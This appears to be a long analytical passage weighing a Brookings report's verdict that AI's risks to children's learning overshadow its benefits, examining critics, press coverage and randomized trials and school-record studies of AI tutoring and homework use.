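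Some simple arithmetic, which is not from Brookings, shows how damage to a child's capacity could undo a benefit. Suppose that what a student learns in a year is her capacity to learn (her attention, reasoning and persistence) multiplied by what she gains from each unit of that capacity. Without AI, both are 1. AI then raises the gain per unit by 20%, to 1.2. If her capacity stays the same, she learns 20% more. But if it falls to 0.833,

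1.2 × 0.833 ≈ 1,

and she learns no more than before. A loss of more than about 17% leaves her worse off than if she had never used AI. In general, a loss of g/(1 + g) cancels a gain of g:

| Gain from AI | Loss of capacity that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |

A percentage loss can cancel a larger percentage gain, which supports the authors' conclusion, but the difference between the two percentages is slight when the effects are modest. The claim that the risks affect capacity supports the conclusion that they overshadow the benefits only if the loss is also large or lasting.

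A lasting loss would matter a lot. If the student's capacity fell by 4% a year while the boost from AI stayed at 20%, she would still be about 2% ahead after four years. After five, she would be about 2% behind with AI and about 18% behind in an exam without it. But if AI improved her reading enough to raise her capacity by 2% a year, she would be about 32% ahead after five years.

Some students can also end up worse off even when the average improves. Suppose four students all get the 20% boost, but one of them also loses 30% of her capacity. She ends up 16% behind where she would have been, while the group is 11% ahead on average. A school board might conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, but her parents could reasonably disagree.

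The study did not measure any of the quantities in this calculation:

- how much AI raises what students get out of their lessons
- how much capacity they lose, and whether it returns when they stop
- how many children use AI narrowly, widely or both ways
- how far each benefit depends on the capacity at risk

"Overshadow" is therefore a judgment about priority, not a sum of measured effects. Such a judgment can still be sensible. If 11-year-olds are using chatbots to avoid learning how to write a paragraph, a school should probably deal with that before it buys software that gives better feedback on paragraphs, even if the software is very good. The unconfirmed 56 to 44 split between harms and benefits doesn't provide a sum of effects either, because it counts opinions.

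### Have the harms already happened?

The authors describe the harms with varying confidence. They titled their section on risks "AI Can Diminish Learning if Overused With No Guardrails", and AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part III* points out that they chose "can" rather than "will". In the slides, they call the project a study of potential outcomes "if AI deployment continues its current course", so their verdict is partly a forecast. But in a passage that Michigan Public quotes, they also write that "the damages it has already caused are daunting".

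Showing that AI has already done damage takes different evidence from forecasting that it will, and some of the evidence offered for damage measures something else. Roytburg describes research in which each additional human essay contributed two to eight times as many unique ideas as each additional ChatGPT essay. *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, written by an English teacher, presents this comparison under the words "AI use diminishes creativity", but the comparison shows that ChatGPT's essays resemble one another. To find out whether students had become less creative, researchers would have to see what students who had used ChatGPT wrote without it.

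fitzyhistory concludes from the report that AI's benefits remain theoretical while its harms are "concrete and immediate". The evidence doesn't divide that neatly. The saving in teachers' planning time comes from a trial, while much of the evidence for lost trust and dependence comes from interviews. It is safe to say that some students are skipping work they need to do, because students and teachers both say so. How much they lose by it is still mostly an inference.

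### Is AI the cause, or unguided use?

The authors don't blame AI alone. In the March brief, Brookings attributes many of the harms, particularly to learning, largely to adding a powerful technology to school structures that have barely changed since the late nineteenth century. The slides also refer to "expanding passenger mode", where "passenger mode" is the authors' term for students turning up but doing the bare minimum. The word "expanding" implies that some students already did this before chatbots.

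This makes the headline harder to interpret. "The risks of AI" could mean the risks of the software, of the software in unreformed schools, or of leaving children alone with it. Each would need a different remedy. To separate them, researchers could give one group of students a chatbot with guidance, a second the same chatbot without guidance, and a third no chatbot. If only the unguided group fell behind, the lack of guidance would be the main cause.

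The blog post *AI Reports and Their Tricks* raises a different objection. It argues that the two main findings, that well-designed AI helps and overreliance on AI hurts, are close to tautologies, because "well-designed" already implies good results and "overreliance" already means too much reliance. It proposes deleting the word "well" to see whether the first claim still holds.

This is partly fair. "Narrow" use has the same weakness when Winthrop includes good teaching in the definition. But the authors could avoid the problem by defining narrow use by features anyone can check in advance, such as whether the tool gives hints or full answers and whether a teacher has approved the content. The claim that tools that give hints help students more than tools that give answers could be false, so it isn't a tautology.

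The same author also argues that a tool's effects don't depend only on how people use it. At the 2010 World Cup, a new type of ball flew so unpredictably that players had to change their strategies, although the rules were the same. AI may similarly change what homework is, even for a student who never cheats, because her teacher can no longer assume that she wrote it. The authors' own account of trust supports this. They also blame product design, since companies make companion chatbots that flatter users and keep them talking, partly so that the products will be widely used.

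### Should home and school count together?

In their commentary, the authors explicitly include unsupervised AI use outside school among the threats to students. The first premise justifies this, because a child uses the same brain at home and at school. Winthrop told Education Week that children who get used to flattery from AI companions, often outside school, may become unable to take feedback, which she considers central to teaching and learning.

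Homework further blurs the boundary between AI use in and out of school. The slides include a chart of ChatGPT use falling during the summer, which suggests that much of it is connected with schoolwork, whether students do it at school or at home. A school that assigns an essay has some responsibility for how students write it at home.

It therefore makes sense to consider school and home use together when judging how AI affects children's lives, but doing so can mislead a school deciding what to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reading tutor at school raises a child's test score by three points, while a companion app at home lowers it by five by keeping her up at night. The overall judgment that AI has hurt her score is correct, but if the school responds by dropping the tutor, her net loss grows from two points to five.

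### Penuel's review

The most substantial outside assessment is Penuel's March 2026 review, which the journal *Education Review* reprinted in April. Penuel is a professor of learning sciences and human development. According to the journal's note, he previously spent 13 years directing evaluation research at a center for technology in learning.

He found the report useful for anticipating benefits and harms. He also praised its breadth, which the National Education Policy Center thinks gives decision makers a wide range of ideas. For example, a ministry that had thought only about cheating would learn from the report to ask about data, AI companions and the accuracy of free tools.

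His main objection to the reasoning is that the authors don't weigh evidence by quality or type, which leaves readers to draw "divergent conclusions". The same discussion includes a trial of lesson planning, a survey about teenagers' friendships and a teacher's remark about students who can't think. A reader who trusts experiments most might come away fairly hopeful about AI for teachers and unsure about nearly everything else, while one who trusts classroom experience might want chatbots removed from schools immediately, and both could cite the report accurately.

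The authors could have weighted the evidence without using a single score, by marking whether each of the 12 benefits and risks rested on experiments with children, experiments with adults, surveys or testimony. Readers would then have seen at once which harms were well established and which were informed worries.

Penuel also concludes that the report has less impact because the authors are reluctant to assess decisively whether future benefits can outweigh the current risks. They say that the risks outweigh the benefits now and that there is still time to change this. But a government deciding whether to pay for AI tutors until 2030 needs to know whether a well-run program would be worth the money. It needs an estimate of both the gain and the loss of capacity from the earlier arithmetic, under good conditions. The authors describe those conditions but don't estimate how likely schools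 are to meet them or how much students would then gain.

"Reluctance" may be a little harsh, because nobody had the evidence in 2025 to settle whether the risks overshadow the benefits. Still, the study could have said what evidence would change its conclusion, such as a certain gain, after two years of guided use, on tests that students take without AI.

Penuel's remaining objections concern the recommendations, including how to choose among them and who should carry them out. Brookings' brief, also from March, has a table that assigns leading and supporting roles to eight groups, from governments to students. That answers part of the criticism. But for the first recommendation, on changing what students do in school, Brookings writes that all eight groups have a role to play, which gives officials little help in deciding whom to hold responsible.

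### Critics who found the report too hopeful

Other critics agree about the risks but reject the optimism about solutions. The English teacher welcomed the findings on risk but called the proposed solutions "wildly optimistic absent a revolutionary change", because technology companies have the money and influence to block strong regulation. The teacher also expects heavier workloads and staff cuts to cancel out any time teachers save. If so, students would gain little from one of the six benefits.

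fitzyhistory agrees that schools have hardly changed in over a century and asks why they would start now. The authors write that AI should not drive educational change, but in his view they offer nothing else that could. He also thinks it unambitious to ask each group to advance just one recommendation in three years, after such a frank opening.

*AI risks outweigh benefits in schools* (2026), a blog post published the day the report came out, goes further. Its author doubts that anyone can use AI to advance children's education and objects that the report's authors overlook the destruction on which generative AI is built, which occurs before any child uses it. The study's questions about students don't cover that harm. The blog post's author also asks which teaching tasks a machine could take over, since schools hire teachers to plan lessons and respond to students' work.

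The post's author wrongly quotes the National Education Policy Center as accusing the Brookings report of "methodological cover for predetermined conclusions" about AI, an error that could easily spread. Penuel's review didn't appear until two months after the post. The quotation comes from B. Robinson's earlier review of a report by a different organization, Bellwether. The center published that review in December 2025.

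The authors respond to pessimists that the risks come from human choices and are "neither inevitable nor immutable". In the commentary, they argue that educational uses of AI have not yet become entrenched, and they note that 31 American states had published guidance or policies on AI in schools by December 2025. Winthrop has also praised the American Federation of Teachers for creating an academy that aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. She said the union's president told her that teachers had been left out of decisions about social media and had to be included this time.

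These examples show that institutions can react faster than they did to smartphones, but not yet that students are better off, since a state can publish guidance without teachers reading it. It is also debatable how much time is left to act. Vilcarino cites a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which 86% of American students had used AI during the 2024–25 school year. Many students have probably settled on how to use AI for homework, while their schools may still be deciding how to teach with it.

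The authors reply to people who think the verdict is too strong mainly with their caveats about how little anyone can predict. Mishra describes the AI use they recommend as closer to a prescription than a firehose. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks they want a ban, but it doesn't address Penuel's complaint about how they handled the evidence they had.

### How the wording changed in the press

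Most readers saw the conclusion in a headline or an opening sentence, and its wording changed as outlets passed it on. For example, EdSource's *Report finds artificial intelligence risks in education outweigh the benefits* retells NPR's story about the report, and the site ParentsTogether republished EdSource's version.

| Where | Verb | Time limit | What is "potential" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, report page | overshadow | "at this point in its trajectory" | nothing |
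| Brookings, March brief | overshadow | "current trajectory" | the risks |
| Michigan Public (NPR), headline | outweigh | none | nothing |
| Michigan Public (NPR), first sentence | overshadow | "currently" | nothing |
| Roytburg (*Fortune*), article | overshadow | "currently" | the benefits |
| Vilcarino (Education Week) | outweigh | none | nothing |
| EdSource | outweigh | none | the benefits |
| National Education Policy Center | outweigh | "currently" | the harms |

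NPR's headline uses "outweigh", which suggests that somebody measured the risks against the benefits. "Overshadow" is vaguer and better suits a judgment about priority. The headline also doesn't limit the claim to the present. That omission matters more than the word choice, because the authors' case for acting now depends on the balance being able to change. The headline also places the problem "in schools", although much of the use that worries the authors happens elsewhere.

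The March brief calls the risks "potential" but not the benefits. *Fortune* and EdSource apply the word only to the benefits, which makes the risks sound more certain than the benefits. The authors' slides apply it to both, which is probably the fairest choice.

*Fortune*'s headline omits the comparison of risks and benefits and says that teachers call AI "brain-rotting junk food". The closest phrase in the article is "fast food of education", which Roytburg attributes to one expert. She also writes near the top that AI is causing a "great unwiring" of students' brains, but further down she describes this as something experts fear. *Piedmont Exedra* reports that the damage to children's development "simply can't be offset" by gains in productivity, but the authors wrote only that the risks may prevent the benefits.

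Winthrop, who led the study, also dropped some of these qualifications. She told Education Week that the risks "are undermining" young people's ability to think independently, take feedback and relate to one another, which gave reporters little reason to include the word "potential".

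## What studies that measure learning directly have found

To find out what a student has learned, researchers have to test her without a chatbot, because her grades while using one show what the two can do together. They have done this in randomized trials, which decide by chance who gets AI, and by analyzing records of what students did on their own. Several of the largest studies came out in 2026, after Brookings had finished its literature review, so they are a fair test of a conclusion it had already reached. They support the concern that children will let AI do their work and learn less, but some also found gains that one would not expect from a general verdict against AI.

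Most trials report effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 education trials in which the median effect was half as large, at 0.10 SD.

### Trials with schoolchildren

Contractor and Reyes of Middlebury College summarize 14 other experiments that compared AI with no AI and then tested students unaided. Most involved university students, but a few involved children.

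In the best-known study, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had 839 high school students in Turkey practice math with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Plain GPT-4 raised scores during practice by 48%, but on the exam that followed, those students did 17% worse than students who had practiced without AI. The students who got hints did almost exactly as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

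In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot in teacher-guided after-school English sessions. The students improved in English and also did better on their school's regular end-of-term exam. This is encouraging for countries where teachers are scarce, but the chatbot may explain only part of the gains, since the program also included a teacher and an after-school class.

Dai and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments at a Chinese high school, in which tenth-graders got AI feedback on their physics homework for five weeks. All the estimated effects were positive, but none was clearly different from zero. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) gave children who were new to programming access to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. The children did far better while they had Codex, but no better on a test right afterward.

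*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which 165 secondary school students got help from either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching. A human tutor reviewed every message that LearnLM drafted. The students with LearnLM did at least as well on every learning outcome as those with a human tutor.

| Trial | Students | AI tool | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
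|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | 839 in high school, Turkey | Plain GPT-4 | No AI | −0.19 SD | Short sessions, one subject |
| Bastani | Same trial | GPT-4 giving hints | No AI | −0.01 SD | Same |
| De Simone | 759 in secondary school, Nigeria | Microsoft Copilot with a teacher | No AI | +0.24 SD in English, +0.21 SD on the school exam | Several changes at once |
| Dai | 349 in grade 10, China | AI feedback on homework | No AI feedback | +0.03 to +0.21 SD | Too small to detect modest gains |
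| Kazemitabaar | 69 aged 10 to 17 | Codex | No AI | −0.05 SD at once, +0.41 SD after a week | Very small |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 in secondary school, UK | LearnLM with a human checking | Human tutor | At least as good | No group without a tutor |

In this table, only the Nigerian trial found a clear gain over having no AI, and the only clear harm came from plain GPT-4. Small changes in how children use a tool can also affect learning. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found that secondary school students who had to take notes while using a chatbot later scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher on reading comprehension than students who only used the chatbot.

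### Trials with university students and adults

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 Middlebury undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open, running GPT-4o. The rest could use only ordinary sources. Everyone then took a short test and returned about a week later to take a longer test and write a second essay, all without help.

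Students with access to AI answered 63.5% of the first test correctly, compared with 56.3% for students without it, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations (SD). A week later the gain was 0.21 SD, but that result is less certain. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. On the second essay, the AI group scored 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

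The evidence that the gain lasts has weakened as the paper has been revised. In March 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported an immediate gain of 0.25 SD and found that all of it remained a week later. Their estimate of the share remaining fell to about three-quarters in July and just over half by October. Some of the immediate gain may also come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Without the students who admitted to this, the immediate gain falls to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

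The researchers also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. They classified 61% of the students who used it as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. The students who had the AI do the work handed in much better essays than the control group, but a week later that advantage was gone. This seems to support Brookings' distinction between AI that helps a student think and AI that replaces thinking, but the group was only about six of the roughly 70 students who used the ChatGPT account. The July version, which used a different classification, put the share who had the AI do the work at 32%.

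The students chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who delegated may have differed from the others to begin with. Experiments that assign people to different ways of using the same tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish trial and the one on note-taking. Steering students away from ready-made answers raised their later scores in four of them but not in the other two. A purpose-built programming tutor at a Munich university taught students no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. At the University of Nottingham, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

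*Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025) found that people learned more about writing by practicing with AI than by practicing alone. In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on clear writing, then practiced rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that revised it instantly, practiced alone, or didn't practice. On a new letter, without AI, the people who had used the tool beat those who had practiced alone by 0.38 SD, and by 0.41 SD the next day, although they had put in less effort. In a later experiment, people who only saw an AI-written example improved as much as people who practiced with the tool. In this task, a good example to imitate seems to have helped more than hard work.

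GPT-4o scored the cover letters on the same writing principles that the AI tool applied, which may have favored people who had learned to write like the tool. Human judges saw a smaller difference. They preferred a letter 54% of the time when its writer had practiced with AI, compared with 50% when the writer had practiced alone. Cover letters are also short and formulaic, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old learning to build an argument.

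Averages across such different experiments are hard for a school to use. Contractor and Reyes put the mean effect in the 14 other trials at 0.19 SD, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.29. That average includes dental students in Wuhan, who gained 0.67 SD on a test of operating skills, and the Turkish students, who lost 0.19 SD with plain GPT-4.

Some reviews have had worse problems. NEPC, which published Penuel's review, also carried the news that a Nature Portfolio journal had retracted an analysis of 51 studies that reported large or moderate benefits from ChatGPT. Another article on its site criticizes the practice of comparing AI with a control group and then pooling the results. That criticism is fair when the pooled tools have little in common, but only a control group could show that the hints in Turkey did not help.

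### What happens when students choose for themselves

In all these trials, researchers decided which students could use AI, and often which tool. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, an official whose team funds pilots of AI in education asks whether carefully designed projects like these overlook the larger issue of what students do with AI on their own.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the largest study on the subject. It uses 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. By June 2025, about 80% of them used AI, most commonly the chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek.

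Students who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared how much students' exam scores changed after they started using AI with how much scores changed over the same months among students who never used it. Jain and Stemper used a similar method in their study of 3G. Before the AI users started, the two groups' average scores had moved in parallel and differed by about 0.2%.

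After about six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Exam scores fell by about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and by about 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. The drop was largest in social science subjects such as politics and geography, which trials rarely cover, and smallest in Chinese.

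Strömberg and colleagues estimate that half of the students who had used AI for more than five months had handed their homework over to it completely. They didn't observe students copying answers, but inferred full outsourcing when a student finished an assignment in under 45 minutes, faster than even the quickest students without AI. The inference is reasonable because these students also got high homework scores and very low exam scores.

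Another event could have caused both the AI use and the lower scores. For example, a teenager might get her first smartphone in March, install a chatbot and some games the same week, and do badly in April because of the games. The researchers have good evidence against this. In 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI, plenty of them must still have got phones, fallen ill or lost interest in school. Yet only five students in the whole sample lost more than 20% over six months without using AI.

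The size of the effect is still surprising. A 20% fall equaled 1.4 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. Part of the explanation is statistical, because averaging a student's scores over seven to nine subjects evens out good and bad results and narrows the spread between students. In math alone the loss was 0.84 SD, still more than four times the loss in the Turkish trial. The researchers estimate that the time students saved on homework was only 5% or 6% of their weekly study time. They suggest that homework is an especially effective form of practice and that students who outsource it probably outsource other work too. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either.

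The losses of 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam call for more caution. They apply to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, when few people in the county used it. The average loss for all users was 7% on each exam. The researchers also had only one or two entrance exam results per student, so they couldn't check whether the two groups' scores had been moving in parallel beforehand.

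In the United States, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analyzed 3.2 million sessions on ALEKS, an online math platform, between 2015 and 2025. They didn't know which students used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but this is much harder with a graph problem, where they have to read a plot and move things around on the screen. A general change in students or in the platform should affect both kinds of problem.

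After ChatGPT came out, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems. By late 2025 it was down 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. Students also sped up on word problems in unsupervised college placement tests but not in supervised ones, which suggests that they had not simply become quicker at math.

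The researchers could measure learning only on the college placement tests, using 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had assigned at random. On supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a 95% range from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the supervised result as a fall from about 80% correct to about 60%. This overstates the estimated fall, because cutting the odds by 25% would take a student from 80% correct (odds of four to one) to 75% (three to one).

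The jump in unsupervised scores is strong evidence that students were getting help. The evidence that this help caused the lower supervised scores is weaker. Word problems take more reading than graph problems, so a decline in reading skills after the pandemic could have lowered supervised scores only on word problems, while AI use hid the decline on unsupervised tests. For middle and high school students, the study has evidence only of less time spent. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS, though the findings don't make the product look good.

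### How AI can raise learning in one place and lower it in another

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from how long students spent studying. At Middlebury, both groups studied for about 33 minutes, because the session was short and there was little else to do. In China, students using AI finished early and did something else. A student who spends 45 minutes on an assignment that used to take 64 would have to learn 42% more per minute to learn the same amount. Among Chinese students who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment, AI users and non-users had similar exam scores, so AI didn't change how much they learned from the same amount of work.

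Contractor and Reyes describe the student's choice in a small mathematical model. She puts effort into reading and into writing, and both give her knowledge. A good essay also earns her a reward, such as a grade, and the more she knows the better the essay will be. AI can make her reading more productive, as a tutor would, or it can write the essay. If it writes the essay, her own work no longer affects the grade, so she does less of it. The change in her knowledge is:

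gain from tutoring − learning she skips by delegating − part of the tutoring gain she loses by delegating

To illustrate this, Contractor and Reyes set all the model's basic quantities to 1. A student without AI then gains 5 units of knowledge. If AI makes her reading 50% more productive, she gains 7.5 units when she writes the essay herself but only 3.25 when AI writes it. AI would have to double the productivity of her reading for her to delegate the essay and still learn as much as she would without AI.

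The numbers are only an illustration, but the model helps explain why a sensible student might delegate an essay to AI even when her own would have been better. Delegating saves her time and effort, and the less she cares about what she learns, the more likely she is to do it. Brookings, too, partly blamed schooling in which children work for grades. A school that bases grades on supervised work gives students a reason to learn the material even when AI could do the homework.

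### How far the results support Brookings

The results on schoolwork support much of the verdict. When children can get answers from a chatbot and nobody checks how they use it, many take the answers and learn less. In the Chinese county, about four in five longer-term users appeared to outsource at least some of their homework. The few users who still worked as long as non-users got no better exam results. It would have been fair to say that the risks of AI for learning overshadowed its benefits in that county at that time.

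The results don't support a broader claim that AI access is bad for learning. The Nigerian students gained from a chatbot with a teacher's guidance, and the Middlebury students gained from ordinary ChatGPT without guidance. The Middlebury result fits poorly with the idea that benefits come from "narrow" AI use and risks from "wide" use, since those students could use a general-purpose chatbot however they liked. But they were undergraduates at a selective college who were paid and supervised. Contractor and Reyes don't think their result means that widespread AI use will raise learning.

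It is also unclear whether AI damages children's capacity to learn, a claim central to Brookings' argument that the risks differ in nature from the benefits. The Chinese students who kept up their homework time had no obvious loss of capacity. But among all users, exam scores kept falling for about six months, possibly because gaps in earlier material made later lessons harder. None of these studies followed students who stopped using AI to see how quickly they caught up, which would be necessary to find out whether the damage lasts.

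The experiments also give a reason for caution about the study's interviews. People are poor judges of how AI affects learning, and even sincere, observant teachers and students can overestimate or underestimate its effect. Before Lira's writing experiment, 65% of a separate group wrongly predicted that practicing alone would teach more than practicing with AI. In Turkey, the students who learned less with GPT-4 didn't realize it. At Middlebury, students who were not given AI thought it would have raised their final test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9.

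Most of the six risks in the Brookings report involve more than test scores, and these studies provide much less evidence about them. Exam results are the closest measure of cognitive development, but they don't show whether a student can judge a source or solve a new kind of problem. The Chinese figures on hours of use are relevant to dependence, though a student can use AI for five hours a week without feeling unable to stop.

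The evidence on inequality is mixed. In the July version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes found that stronger students tended to gain more from AI, which would widen gaps. In the study in China, the strongest third of students lost 24% and the weakest third 16%, so AI narrowed the gap by hurting the strongest students more. Neither study tests Brookings' worry that poorer schools will end up with less accurate tools.

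None of the studies measured whether teachers and students trust each other, but Strömberg and colleagues reported a result that could damage that trust. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores, so a teacher has some reason to worry about a perfect assignment from one of these students.

The studies barely examine social and emotional development or safety. No trial assigned teenagers to confide in a companion app for a year, and such a trial would probably be unethical. The closest result is that Middlebury students enjoyed the task about 11% more with AI, which doesn't measure loneliness. Brookings could still be right about companions even if every trial of AI tutors found large gains.

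### Trials of models that students have stopped using

The Middlebury students used GPT-4o in spring 2025. For the latest version of their paper, posted in October 2026, Contractor and Reyes used Claude Fable 5.1, a far newer model, to help grade the students' essays. School terms and exam dates make such delays hard to avoid.

In July 2026, Brookings published a proposal for dealing with this, *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*. Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue that randomized trials assume a stable product that everyone uses in much the same way, but developers keep changing early AI tools and users keep finding new ways to use them. A state that waits years for a trial may get evidence about a version that no longer exists. Alicea runs a research partnership on teacher training, and McCormick works for a foundation.

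They recommend "implementation R&D", which builds evidence in stages:

1. Researchers check that a tool is practical and run quick tests of specific design choices.
2. They find out whether it changes the behavior it is supposed to change, such as how a teacher plans a lesson.
3. They run a large trial once the tool is stable, schools use it consistently, and early results for teachers and students are improving.

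One example is an AI coach for teachers, made by the organization Teaching Lab. Researchers are comparing the standard version with one that emphasizes student-centered teaching more. The tool records how teachers respond, so nobody has to observe classrooms in person.

Alicea and McCormick say this is "not a substitute for RCTs" (randomized controlled trials). A quick comparison of two versions can be a randomized trial, so their disagreement with defenders of trials is mostly about what to compare and how long to wait.

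A defender could use the Turkish experiment to show what quick tests might miss. If Bastani and colleagues had compared only their two versions of GPT-4, they would have found that the one with hints was 0.18 SD better and might have recommended it to schools. They needed the group without AI to learn that the hints version was no better than no chatbot. Early signs can also mislead. Practice scores rose by 48% in Turkey and homework scores by 18% in China while exam scores fell, so a team that judged progress by completed work would have approved tools that left students worse off.

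Another option is to make the trials faster. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes parallel, practitioner-led trials in biology, chemistry and physics for GCSEs, the exams that students in England usually take at 16. The researchers randomly assigned students to an AI tutor called Medly or to their usual independent revision, so they could still compare what matters most to a school, whether students would do better with the tool than without it.

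Short trials can help a school choose between this year's products, but researchers also need to follow students for years to see the longer-term effects. In China, the full loss on monthly exams took about six months to appear, and the full loss on entrance exams took about two years, so a six-week trial could have missed most of both.

School records can help researchers check whether an old result still holds. Strömberg and colleagues found that the exam penalty after five months of AI use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. The decline was much the same among only those students who had started in October 2022, so changes in which students used AI don't fully explain it. Students or teachers may have adapted, or the tools may have improved.

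*Learning with Machines* (Chen, 2026) describes a registered trial that could help separate the effect of a chatbot from the effect of how students use it. Ninth-graders in eight rural schools spend two hours a day with Doubao, one of the chatbots popular in the Chinese county, but they follow a fixed routine that starts with a short test and moves on to practice at each student's level. If they learn more than their classmates, the losses in the county were probably due more to how students used the chatbot than to the chatbot itself.
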